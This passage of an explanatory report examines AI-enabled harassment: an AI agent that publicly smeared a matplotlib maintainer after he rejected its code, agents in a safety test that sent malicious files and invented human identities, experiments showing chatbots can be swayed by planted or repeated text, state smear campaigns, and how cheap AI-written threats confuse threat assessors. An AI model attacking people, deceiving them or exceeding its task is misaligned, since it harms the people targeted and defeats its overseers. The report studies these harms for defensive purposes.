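Someone who saw only the two posts would probably have thought their author was becoming a resentful stalker. The posts described an injustice, blamed a named volunteer, attributed motives to him and presented the case as part of a wider struggle. The agent expressed satisfaction at having made the accusation "a permanent public record". Its plan to appeal to other maintainers and keep a file of future incidents resembled the early behaviour of a querulant.

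Rathbun conceded the point within a day and moved on to other projects, whereas the kind of grievance Brooks and Barry-Walsh describe hardens over time. The agent had not lost a job, savings or friends to the dispute, and unless Évelyne is right, neither had any person.

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many public denunciations. It is fairly predictable that a model would write one after a rejection if it had a blog and an instruction not to stand down. One reader of Shambaugh's first post called the article a generic "callout" with the details filled in. A model can produce an apology just as easily, so the agent's apology is poor evidence of remorse. It is also unclear whether the agent changed course unprompted. The operator's message about acting more professionally may have come before the apology, as neither the operator nor the agent said exactly when it was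 sent.

A person's grievance can survive an apology, a court order or the loss of their computer, but an agent's imitation of one probably lasts only as long as something in its instructions or memory keeps producing it. OpenClaw agents carry information between sessions only through their files. If Rathbun had saved "Fight back" and Shambaugh's name in its personality file, every later session would have started from them, and it could have pursued him for months, although nobody was angry with him, until somebody deleted the line. There is no sign that this happened.

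The agent's task probably also limited the attack. Shambaugh had blocked only one contribution, and the agent had plenty of other projects to try, whereas a resentful stalker is focused on the target personally. An agent with a single task that one person kept blocking would have more reason to return to that person, so Rathbun's quick retreat is weak evidence of how such an agent would behave.

People can also adopt a grievance that began as an AI agent's imitation of one. Some people who sided with the agent left insults under Shambaugh's own posts. If one of them had become preoccupied with him, an assessor would have faced an ordinary human grievance that started with an AI-written article.

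### What a target who cannot tell would fear

Shambaugh was less afraid than he might have been because he had already identified the author as an agent when the article appeared, and understood that the rant did not come from an "obsessive human" who might want to hurt him. He had also removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and he had time that day to write a reply. He called terror the appropriate response, but he was thinking mainly of what such attacks could do to others, or of an employer's chatbot finding the article when he next applied for a job.

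A target without that knowledge would see that a stranger had gone through years of her work, found her hobbies, diagnosed her insecurities and announced a plan to watch for her response. Before AI agents, that much digging suggested some preoccupation with the target. She could reasonably fear that the author would write to her employer next, or come to her home. In Fissel's study of cyberstalking, victims were more afraid when they thought the motive was revenge, and this article would have given her good reason to think so.

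Caution would be sensible, because mistaking a dangerous person for software could be much worse than the reverse. But the reverse mistake is harmful too, since the target might change her routine or improve her home security, as many stalking victims do, in response to a program that its operator had forgotten to check.

Learning that AI produced the material would not necessarily reassure her. *Generative AI-powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising* (Hsu, 2025) describes Caitlin Roper, an internet activist who was traumatised by AI-made pictures of herself hanging from a noose and on fire, even though she could see that they were false and years of activism had toughened her. Someone who sends a synthetic picture may still hate the person it shows. Shambaugh has far more technical knowledge than most targets, but he could not rule out that a person had wanted him attacked.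 Most targets would need to know who ran the agent, so he wants platforms to make agents traceable to their operators.

### Later cases

Agents deceived and targeted other people later in 2026, though mostly while pursuing some other task. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, disclosed that an agent had sent malicious files to real people during a safety test, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). Glyn Moody (2026) reports in Techdirt that agents in the test also created fake human identities to manipulate people. Separately, OpenAI agents that had taken over an old German-language wiki impersonated one of its administrators, using a username that replaced a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

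*AI被揭網攻後 偽裝網軍抹黑當事人* (2026), a report in 台灣大紀元, the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times, describes the closest parallel to Shambaugh's experience. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas accidentally discovered a break-in by an AI system, which reportedly posed as several people and smeared him. That would go further than Rathbun, which attacked under its own name. But a single news report is weak evidence, and this one may describe the same incident that the British institute disclosed, since both accounts appeared in August and involved invented people.

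By September, hacking by unsupervised agents was in the news often enough that PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) explained it to a general audience. These incidents make it easier to believe than it was in February that the agent in the matplotlib case acted on its own. They don't prove it, because the British agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, where deception is closer to the assigned work than it is in fixing a charting library.

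Reports of people deliberately using agents against someone are harder to check. A commenter under Shambaugh's fourth post wrote that she had deleted a social media page after a stalker programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her. Nobody has confirmed this, and the bots may have followed simple scripts.

On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected both directed and unintentional cases to become more common, and the example he linked to was still Shambaugh's. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, includes the matplotlib case, but it depends on somebody recognising that AI was involved. Shambaugh could recognise this because Rathbun's website identified Rathbun as an agent. If an agent attacks someone under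 an ordinary human name, the target may not report it, and if she does, she will probably report it as harassment by a person.

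## Fabricated documents, invented witnesses and why they are believed

Rathbun attacked Shambaugh under one name and on one blog, and anyone could check what had happened by reading the closed pull request on GitHub. The accusation would have been much harder to answer if four other programmers had written that Shambaugh had treated them the same way. A language model can invent those four people, give each a different writing style, and produce the e-mails he supposedly sent them. This is fabricated corroboration, meaning false documents, accounts or witnesses made to look like independent support for an accusation.

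Stalkers could always forge a letter or open a second account, but keeping up several convincing personalities for months was tedious, and the forger's own spelling and phrasing tended to show through. AI software does most of the tedious work and removes some of the habits of writing that would give the forger away.

### Why five witnesses count for more than one

Suppose a head teacher suspects that one of her staff is taking money from a school-trip fund. Before she hears from any witness, she puts the chance that he did it at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She assumes that a colleague in a position to notice would have a 60% chance of accusing him if he did it, and a 20% chance of accusing him, out of malice or by mistake, if he didn't. An accusation is then three times as likely if he is guilty than if he is innocent. All of the probabilities in this example are invented.

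Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio once for each independent accuser. If $a$ is the chance that a colleague accuses a guilty man, $b$ the chance that a colleague accuses an innocent one, and all $n$ colleagues accuse him,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^n$$

If only one colleague could have noticed, and she accuses him, the odds become 3 to 19, a probability of 14%. If five could have noticed and all five accuse him, the odds become 243 to 19, or 93%.

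The multiplication works only if the accusers are independent, meaning that one person's accusation doesn't make another's more likely, whether the man is guilty or innocent. Five independent people would all accuse an innocent man only about once in 3,000 times. But a colleague who runs five accounts has to decide to lie only once, so the chance of five false accusations is 20%, the same as for one. The five accounts therefore count as one accuser, and the right answer is 14% again. Even 14% is too high, because someone with an honest complaint rarely invents four other people who share it.

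The head teacher usually won't know whether one person is behind the accounts. If $c$ is the chance that one person controls all five, judged before she reads what they wrote, she should multiply the odds by

$$\frac{(1-c)\,a^5 + c\,a}{(1-c)\,b^5 + c\,b}$$

| Chance that one person controls all five accounts | Probability that the man is guilty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 100% | 14% |

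Even a small suspicion that one person made up all five accusations has a large effect, because five separate false accusations are so unlikely. If the man is innocent, a single liar is the most likely explanation, even if the chance of one was only 1% to begin with.

Real cases often fall between fully independent witnesses and a single forger. Five colleagues may sincerely repeat a story they all heard from the same person. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) calls the place where information originated its root, and points out that roots depend on the claim. Two newspaper articles may share a root for one fact and have separate roots for another. The paper also proves that text alone can't always reveal the roots. If the same words could have come from five real witnesses or from one forger, rereading them won't show which. The head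 teacher has to find out who the accusers are, when each first complained, and whether they have talked to one another.

### Experiments on people

People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) traces the finding to experiments from the 1970s. It cites later work in which one repetition made both true and false statements seem more accurate, and an older study in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source. A landlord who skims an accusation in March and forgets where he saw it may therefore find it familiar, and more plausible, when he sees it again in June.

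Repetition can also make one person's opinion seem widely shared. *Inferring the popularity of an opinion from its familiarity* (Weaver et al., 2007) found that people judged an opinion to be more widespread in a group after reading it several times, even when the same member had stated it each time.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested more directly whether independent sources make people more confident in a claim in *The Illusion of Consensus*. Participants read several news articles that made the same economic forecast, based either on different original sources or on a single shared one. Participants were about equally confident in the forecast either way.

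That result may exaggerate how badly people reason. *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, 2022) argued that participants had been unsure whether the original sources really were independent. When the researchers made the independence explicit, people gave more weight to separate sources than to one source repeated. People can evidently apply the principle when told where the information came from, but a harasser with five accounts will conceal that one person runs them all.

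People are also poor at spotting invented people from their words or faces. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), 4,600 participants judged personal profiles of the kind people write for dating, job-hunting and holiday lets, and picked out the AI-written ones barely more often than chance. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family, which a forger can easily supply, as signs of a human author. In a 2022 experiment on photographs of faces, Nightingale and Farid found 48% accuracy, rising to 59% after some training, and participants rated the synthetic faces slightly more trustworthy than real ones. Both experiments used generators that are now several years old, and newer ones are unlikely to be easier to catch. But participants saw one profile or face at a time, whereas a suspicious reader can also check when an account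 was opened and whether anybody knows its owner.

False documents are also more convincing when they look expert. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, cite experiments in which a meaningless equation made research look better to non-experts, and others in which irrelevant brain science made weak explanations more convincing. The false clinical reports about Jane Doe looked similarly technical, with percentage scores for integrity. But Pradhan and Goley note that a number stops persuading people once they can see that its precision is impossible.

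### Planted claims in AI answers

An employer checking on an applicant may now ask a chatbot instead of reading web pages. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily one person can change what such tools report. He reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that he spent 20 minutes on an article for his own website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google Search repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

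Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the tools seemed to treat it more seriously. Gemini did not give its source. Google told him that its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam and that it was working on the problem.

Germain wrote about a subject nobody else had covered, so the AI tools found no page that contradicted his. His claim was also a harmless boast, and some companies may apply stricter safeguards to accusations against named people. The test is therefore weak evidence about smears on politicians, whose names bring up thousands of pages. It is more relevant to smears on private people with little about them online, because a single hostile article could be most of what a chatbot finds. Companies also change these products often, so the trick may work better or worse today.

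When sources conflict, the number of copies can matter more than where they came from. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 openly available models pairs of contradictory facts about fictional people, places and products. With one source on each side, most models favoured a government agency or a newspaper over an ordinary person or a social media user. The researchers then set one government source against two copies of the rival claim, each copy in its own table:

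- When two different social media users supplied the copies, support for the rival claim rose by an average of 34 points.
- When the same user supplied both copies, it rose by 30 points, although there was no additional witness.
- When the rival claim appeared once, with both users named above it, it rose by only 6 points.

The models were therefore influenced mostly by repeated text and hardly at all by how many people it came from. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training of one small model removed up to 79% of the effect, so the weakness can be at least partly fixed.

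A forger can also benefit from splitting a single accusation into several records. Liu and colleagues presented the same 160 words, in the same order, as either one record or four. In four small models, the split raised the text's influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. The models also made the opposite error, giving text from four separate sources 9 to 32 points less influence when it was merged into one record. A victim who collects four real statements in one document might therefore persuade a model less than a harasser who spreads one false statement over four pages, though nobody has tested that exact comparison.

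Paraphrases of a single document can also change a model's answer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave models evidence against the answers they had initially favoured on 1,635 disputed questions. Paraphrases of a single document reversed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 68% for different documents. A reversal took about two paraphrases on average, compared with one and a half different documents. Naphade also asked one model, Llama-3.1-70B, which document had influenced its answer most, and its response was correct for only 26% of questions. An employer who asks a chatbot why it described an applicant as dishonest may therefore get a misleading reason.

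Most of these experiments used small or older models that chose between fixed answers, often without any reasoning. Pradhan and Goley tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and found a related weakness. They inserted a statistically impossible result into a workplace conversation, such as a survey of 2,400 people with a margin of error dozens of times too small. When the models reviewed the claim by itself, most identified the exact flaw, except in one of the three kinds of false statistic, which they usually missed. When they had to weigh the claim against three other sources, impossible figures increased its influence about 74% as much as valid figures did.

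In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the interval as suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the source significant weight. Technical jargon from the wrong field, however, gained a source little influence. Instructions to check the statistics did not solve the problem. The models that came to rely less on false figures also relied less on valid ones.

### State-linked smear campaigns

The best-documented attacks of this kind come from governments, which have more staff and money than any stalker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked the chatbot to polish status reports on campaigns against dissidents. The reports mentioned at least 300 staff in one province, thousands of accounts, and more than 100 tactics.

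Several of the tactics made false claims appear to have independent support. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed them and circulated the pictures as if the posters were authentic. Someone who saw the pictures online would have thought the neighbours were angry. Staff also invented a sex scandal linking three dissidents. One of them, Wang Dan, had previously been accused of sexual abuse, so a reader who looked him up would have found something that seemed to fit the story.

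In August 2023 an obituary and photographs of a gravestone appeared online for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. The ChatGPT user described this campaign, and OpenAI found an X account calling itself Jie's funeral committee that had posted an obituary at that time. Staff reportedly posted abuse at another dissident, Hui Bo, until he answered back, then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also created dozens of copies of his account. OpenAI found five copies on Bluesky, all opened on the same day, which a visitor to any one of them would probably not have noticed.

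Some of the forgeries were meant for officials and companies rather than the public. Staff sent AI-made "screenshots" to a platform as proof of violations that never happened. They also forged US county court documents to try to get material removed. One official described this attempt as unfinished but promising.

These accounts come mainly from an employee who wanted to impress his superiors, and OpenAI could confirm only some of them. It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Most of the matching material OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models, although the user mentioned experiments with Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary image-editing software would have been enough to make Jie's fake gravestone.

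Much of the output reached almost nobody. In one update, the user reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or about 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. In a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, no video on one YouTube channel had been viewed more than four times. However, the user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up, and a person can find 50,000 hostile posts distressing even if nobody else reads them.

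Two other operations did better by reaching audiences that others had already built. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at several countries. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists. Its staff used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 pieces. The staff also used it to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

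The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre, staffed by local people who apparently believed the work was genuine. Its organisers also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the organisers claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded some schools to hold activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a divisive Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news site then reported on it, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

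| Material | Where it went | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50,000 posts (Chinese) | More than 200 Western platforms | Fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments |
| Batches of AI-written comments (Iranian) | Social media | Few likes, views or replies |
| Nearly 100 articles by invented journalists (Iranian) | About a dozen outlets | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
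| A forged official request (Russian) | Schools in Peru | At least one event, then a politician's response in Poland |

OpenAI concluded that campaigns which placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. The comparison is loose, since long articles and comments differ in more than where they appear, and a page's followers don't all read every article. OpenAI's February report has a cleaner comparison, in which some posts from a Russian-linked network received tens of thousands of views while others from the same AI-generated batch received almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

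Placement probably matters even more in private harassment, because the harasser often needs to convince only one person. A forged complaint to the target's manager can get her fired even if nobody shares it. Volume still helps the harasser because it distresses the target, and if AI search tools count copies as the experimental models did, fifty pages that no person reads could also affect a chatbot's answer about her.

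Older methods of faking agreement are still used. OpenAI also described a network called Sneer Review, in which one account posted a comment and several others replied to make the discussion look spontaneous. Organisations can also appear credible by claiming ties to trusted institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that IBI, an institute promoted by an influence operation, listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Readers could have checked with UNICEF, but most people don't contact the organisations a website names.

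### Who acts on false evidence

A false accusation does most of its practical damage when somebody with power over the target acts on it. How much that person checks first depends partly on which mistake they fear more. If the head teacher thinks that leaving a guilty man in charge of the fund is nine times as bad as suspending an innocent one, she should suspend the accused once the probability of guilt passes 10%. In the earlier example, a single accuser had already raised it to 14%, so invented witnesses would add little to her decision. They matter more for dismissal or prosecution, where the person deciding wants to be much surer.

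Schools have strong reasons to act quickly. In January 2024 a recording circulated in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of a Maryland high school, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school district put him on leave, he received threats, and police guarded his home. Three months later police charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, alleging that he had used AI to make the recording because Eiswert was investigating him over school money. Without admitting guilt, Darien accepted a conviction in 2025 for disrupting the school, and a judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

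According to police, the recording was first e-mailed to three teachers, one of whom passed it to a student. Anyone who then heard about it from two teachers would have seemed to have two witnesses, although neither had been in the room. Investigators traced the e-mail account and asked outside experts to analyse the audio. The district would have had difficulty tracing the account, since providers seldom give account records to anyone without a legal order.

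Employers have fewer formal duties to check accusations, particularly before they hire someone. In the United States, an employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a background-check company's report must first give the applicant a copy. That rule generally does not cover a manager who looks the applicant up online, so the applicant may never learn what the manager read. An existing employee usually has a better chance to hear and answer an accusation. The Chinese reports described officers making false accusations to employers and landlords, who would find it hard to question a police officer.

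Editors check pitches inconsistently. Press Gazette, a trade publication, keeps a running list of fake authors and notes that commissioning editors sometimes catch them before publication. In the Iranian case, NPR reports that the Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four invented authors. Another of the invented journalists posted on the American site Daily Kos, in a section that staff do not review before publication. Readers may not know whether anyone has reviewed the article they are reading.

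Fake reporters can also approach real people for quotations. Tom's Hardware describes The Wire by Acutus, a site that used bots with invented bylines to request written interviews. One recipient grew suspicious of the e-mail's loaded questions and forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI safety nonprofit. Johnston found that most of the site's 94 articles were entirely machine-generated. A harasser could use the same method to collect genuine remarks about a target from her colleagues and publish them beside invented ones.

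Police often have to respond to a report before they can check it, for example when a caller says there is a gunman at the target's address. They can investigate afterwards, but the investigation can harm an innocent person. Some of the victims in the British helpline records went through such an investigation after their stalkers falsely accused them. Several complaints that appear to come from different people could make an investigation more likely and prolong it.

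**Courts** check more than the others, though later. Under the US federal rules of evidence, someone who presents a document must offer enough proof for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, which is a low standard. The other side can then challenge it. A harasser can submit a signed statement from an invented witness, but that witness can't come to court and answer questions, so fabricated corroboration should rarely survive a full trial. It is more likely to be believed in a request for a temporary protection order, which a judge can often grant after hearing only one side.

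All of these people would detect many forgeries if they contacted the supposed source through a number or address they found themselves. A Peruvian school that phoned the education authority would have learned that nobody there had written the letter. Such a call takes ten minutes, but an office that receives forty plausible complaints a week may not make it.

### When people dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made

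The better known fabrication becomes, the easier it is for a guilty person to claim that real evidence is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults real political scandals, followed by different responses from the politician involved. Politicians who called the story misinformation won back some support among participants who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had watched it on video.

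Most of the evidence stalking victims have is of the less protected kind, such as texts, e-mails and screenshots. Video may also protect them less than it did in those experiments, because AI can now produce convincing footage.

The earlier arithmetic shows how this hurts victims. Suppose five colleagues independently report seeing a woman's former partner outside her office. If the person deciding thinks there is a 10% chance that she invented all five, and otherwise uses the head teacher's numbers, their combined weight falls from 93% to 25%. Other people's forgeries have made her harder to believe, though she has done nothing wrong. Her colleagues can repair most of the damage by giving their names and speaking to the investigator separately, which invented witnesses can't do.

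Authorities can make this mistake too, as a case in Pennsylvania shows. In 2021 police and prosecutors accused Raffaela Spone of harassing girls from her daughter's cheerleading squad with anonymous messages and doctored images. They described a video of one girl vaping as a deepfake, meaning a realistic AI forgery. Outside experts doubted that it was fake, and prosecutors later dropped the claim, but headlines around the world had already repeated it. The video was most likely real. In 2022 a jury convicted Spone of harassment over the messages.

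Tesla's lawyers made the same argument in court after the family of Walter Huang sued the company in 2019 over his death in a crash the year before. They declined to confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, arguing that famous people are frequent targets of deepfakes. The judge said this would let anybody famous avoid responsibility for what they had said, and in 2023 she tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. A private stalking victim is less likely to have lawyers who can challenge such an argument.

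Victims may also lose credibility for using AI innocently. A frightened woman who struggles to put fourteen months of incidents in order might ask a chatbot to turn her notes into a clear statement for the police. If an officer's detection software then flags the statement as AI-written, it may be right about the wording, but the result doesn't show whether her former partner was outside the house. General suspicion is a poor substitute for checking, as it was for the models that Pradhan and Goley told to verify statistics. A screenshot proves little either way, because software can fake one in seconds. An original message on the victim's phone, with a matching entry in the phone company's records, is much harder for a stalker to explain away.

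## What threats, volume and effort still tell an assessor

When a stranger sends a judge forty long letters in a month, a threat assessor can no longer tell whether he spent a month of evenings writing them or generated them with AI in an afternoon. The difference matters because a man who spends his evenings writing to a judge he has never met is probably preoccupied with her, and preoccupied people seem more likely to approach in person.

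### Why effort used to reveal commitment

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how an action can reveal something hidden about a person if it is harder for some people than for others. A difficult qualification can persuade an employer that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, because a less able person would have found it too much trouble to earn. Sending forty letters shows commitment in a similar way, because someone who was only mildly annoyed would have lost interest after two.

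Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the people who write angrily to judges will later try to approach one. Suppose also that 30% of these future approachers send forty letters in a month, but only 1% of the other writers do. Someone who sends forty letters then has a 23% chance of being a future approacher. If software makes letters so easy to produce that 40% of the future approachers and 20% of the others send forty, that chance falls to 2%. Although slightly more of the dangerous writers now send forty letters, an assessor can learn almost nothing from the volume because so many harmless people write just as much.

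Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured a collapse of this kind in hiring. They studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where they could see how closely each application fitted the job and how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models, a closely tailored application reflected effort and predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Employers, in turn, favored tailored applications. An increase of one standard deviation in tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. In April 2023 the site introduced an AI tool for writing applications. Among applications written with the tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. Once language models were in wide use, tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

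Nobody has made the same measurement for threatening letters, which differ from job applications. Nearly every job applicant wants to look keen, but many angry people will never think of automating their letters, and a stalker usually isn't trying to convince an assessor of anything. Still, like the employer, the assessor can't tell from the letters alone whether someone wrote them all himself.

### What volume and direct threats predicted before AI

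Meloy (2011), in *Approaching and Attacking Public Figures*, a review for the US National Academies, compared six studies of people who wrote to or pursued politicians and celebrities. In four of them, researchers tried to predict who would go on from communicating to approaching, and they classified 76% to 83% of people correctly. Repeated communication with the target, or contact with other public figures as well, was a predictor in all four. Meloy took this as a sign of "energy and fixation" in the sender.

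An agent can supply much of the energy behind a harassment campaign. Researchers measure intensity by how often someone makes contact, for how long, by how many routes and with how many public figures. Software can increase the frequency, the routes and the number of targets in an afternoon. Bulk e-mail could already send one complaint to two hundred politicians, but the copies were identical and easy to recognise. A language model can write each politician a different letter. Duration is harder to inflate because the time has to pass, but an agent may have done the work for most of a four-month campaign.

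The medium also seems to matter. Meloy describes a 2007 study of letters and e-mails to members of the US Congress, in which letter writers were more likely than e-mail senders to approach, to show symptoms of severe mental illness and to contact several people. About half of the messages in both groups contained threatening language, so threats don't explain the difference. Effort might explain it, since a letter takes more work to send than an e-mail. But people who still wrote letters in the 2000s probably differed from e-mail users in other ways too.

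Severe mental illness was another predictor of approach, and assessors sometimes recognise it from the writing, for example when sentences lose their thread or a letter contains many invented words. A chatbot can turn such a letter into tidy prose. An assessor could therefore mistake a very ill person for an ordinary complainant, as well as a mildly annoyed person for a committed one.

Even before chatbots, direct threats were a poor guide to who would approach a public figure. In most of the studies Meloy reviewed, people who made threats were less likely to approach than people who didn't, and some practitioners concluded that they could ignore threats. Meloy calls this a logical error, because between 21% and 41% of the people who made direct threats in five of the studies still approached. These percentages can't be applied to threateners in general, because the two oldest studies deliberately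 included as many approachers as non-approachers, which pushes the figures up.

Attackers seldom warn their targets. Nobody who attacked an American public figure in the second half of the twentieth century had directly threatened the target or told the police beforehand. A US Secret Service study of attackers and people who came close to attacking found that 23% had communicated with the target, but 77% had spoken or written *about* the target to somebody. An assessor who read only messages sent to the target would have missed most of them.

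### The same threat from different people

The older studies disagreed about threats, perhaps because they mixed people with different motives. James, Farnham and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Threats to public figures and association with approach*, using cases referred to a risk assessment company. They began with 140 consecutive cases and excluded 14 in which no communication preceded the approach. They collected the data while the cases were open, so they could establish that each threat came before any approach. Their definition of a threat included harm to someone's reputation or finances as well as violence.

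Of the remaining 126 people, 51 were aggrieved and 42 wanted a relationship (intimacy seekers and incompetent suitors combined). People who wanted a relationship were more likely to approach (20 of 42, or 47.6%) than people with a grievance (14 of 51, or 27.5%).

In the full sample, having threatened the target made no difference to whether someone approached. Three-quarters of those who approached had made a threat, and so had 79% of those who stayed away. No type of threat separated the two groups either, although those who approached had made more direct threats on average. Indirect threats are vague ones, such as a warning that the target will be sorry. When James and colleagues looked at each motive separately, they found that indirect threats had opposite meanings for different motives.

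| Made indirect threats | Among those who approached | Among those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved | 9 of 14 (64.3%) | 11 of 37 (29.7%) |
| Relationship-seeking | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 10 of 22 (45.5%) |

Aggrieved people who approached had also made more threats in total. The total number of threats was unrelated to approach among relationship seekers.

The purpose of a threat mattered too. Of the 27 people in the full sample who threatened mainly to cause distress, only two approached. Aggrieved people who threatened to make the target do something approached more often (11 of 27). James and colleagues suggest that the first group had already got what they wanted by upsetting the target, and connect the result with an older distinction between "howlers", who make threats, and "hunters", who act.

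An agent suits a howler well because it can upset somebody every day with almost no effort from the howler. AI-written threats may therefore come disproportionately from people who will never approach their targets in person, but this is an inference from the howler's motive, and nobody has counted the cases.

Among aggrieved people who made threats, the factor most strongly related to approach was the number of ways they communicated, such as letters, e-mails, telephone calls and texts. Software makes this number easy to inflate. A threat assessor described to Mother Jones a case in which somebody got around a ban, used a chatbot to write threats quickly, and sent them to several victims from at least ten e-mail accounts. Those accounts count as one way of communicating, but automated texts and calls could add others.

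The study is small, and James and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran, which was more than 30 for the aggrieved group alone. If nothing were related to approach, one or two of these would still have looked significant by chance. Sixteen were significant, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be an accident, although many of the tests overlap. Any single result is much less secure. James and colleagues advise caution about results with a p-value above 0.01, and the p-value for indirect threats was 0.024. The odds of approach were about four times as high for aggrieved people who made such threats, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 1.2 and 15.6.

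The evidence on relationship seekers is weaker still. Only three of the tests on them were significant, and two of those concerned the same indirect threats. Almost three-quarters of the aggrieved pursued people at banks, companies and other organisations, while 78% of the relationship seekers pursued performers. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from how easy it is to reach an office or a stage door.

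An assessor can use these results only after working out the motive. James and colleagues could not classify three cases, two of which were aggressive Twitter campaigns with no obvious motive. If software writes most of a campaign, more cases may lack an obvious motive.

### What cheap threats would do to these figures

In the aggrieved group, 9 of the 20 people who made indirect threats approached (45.0%), compared with 5 of the 31 who made none (16.1%). If software wrote the threats and an assessor could learn nothing from them, the assessor would have to fall back on the group's base rate of 14 in 51 (27.5%).

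If software adds indirect threats to everybody's messages without changing what people do afterwards, the 31 who made no such threats join the 20 who did, and the assessor has only the overall rate of 14 in 51. If it adds threats for only some of the 31, the rate for threateners falls part of the way towards that overall rate. The rate for the rest stays at 16.1%, though it covers fewer people.

Both figures move towards the base rate if software also removes threats, as a chatbot might when someone asks it to make an angry draft sound more reasonable. Let $u$ be the share of senders whose software decides whether a threat appears, regardless of what they intend. If indirect threats remain as common as before, the approach rate among people whose messages contain one is

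$$(1-u)\times 45.0\% + u\times 27.5\%$$

The rate for people whose messages contain none rises in the same way, from 16.1% towards 27.5%.

| What the software does | Approach rate with indirect threats | Approach rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the observed figures) | 45.0% | 16.1% |
| Adds threats for half of those who made none | 32.4% | 16.1% |
| Adds threats for everybody | 27.5% | Nobody left in this group |
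| Decides the wording for half of all senders | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Decides the wording for all senders | 27.5% | 27.5% |

This hypothetical calculation assumes that people who will approach and people who won't are equally likely to use the software. If howlers use it more, the threats could lose their predictive value much sooner. In the study, 26 aggrieved people neither approached nor made indirect threats. If just 13 of them began adding such threats by software and nobody else changed, 9 of 33 threateners would approach (27%), against 5 of the other 18 (28%). If all 26 did so, aggrieved people whose messages contained no indirect threats would be more likely to approach than those who made them.

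### Signs that still take a person

Offline behaviour should lose less of its value as a warning sign. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, surveyed 257 adults who said they had threatened somebody between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 133 said they had later used or attempted physical violence. The violent participants differed little from the others in whether they had threatened the target directly (83.5% against 73.4%), but much more in whether they had researched, planned or prepared an attack (68% against 19%). Planning, a burst of activity directed at the target, and a first act of violence unrelated to the plan were each associated with roughly three times the odds of violence, after the researchers allowed for the other two.

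These figures may be unreliable because the participants came from a website where people do small online jobs for money, and they described their own past behaviour. Twenty-four of the 133 reported an actual or attempted homicide, which is implausibly many for such a group, so some answers were probably careless or untrue. However, other studies of attackers support the importance of planning.

Software can imitate the burst of activity, because an agent can go from one message a week to fifty a day without its operator becoming any more agitated. It can also do some of the research. But it can't hit anybody, and most preparation for an attack still requires a person to go somewhere or get something. Five kinds of evidence should therefore remain useful:

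- **Travel.** A man who has never left his own country and then books a flight to the target's city has spent money and given up time. An agent could make the booking, but he still has to board the plane.
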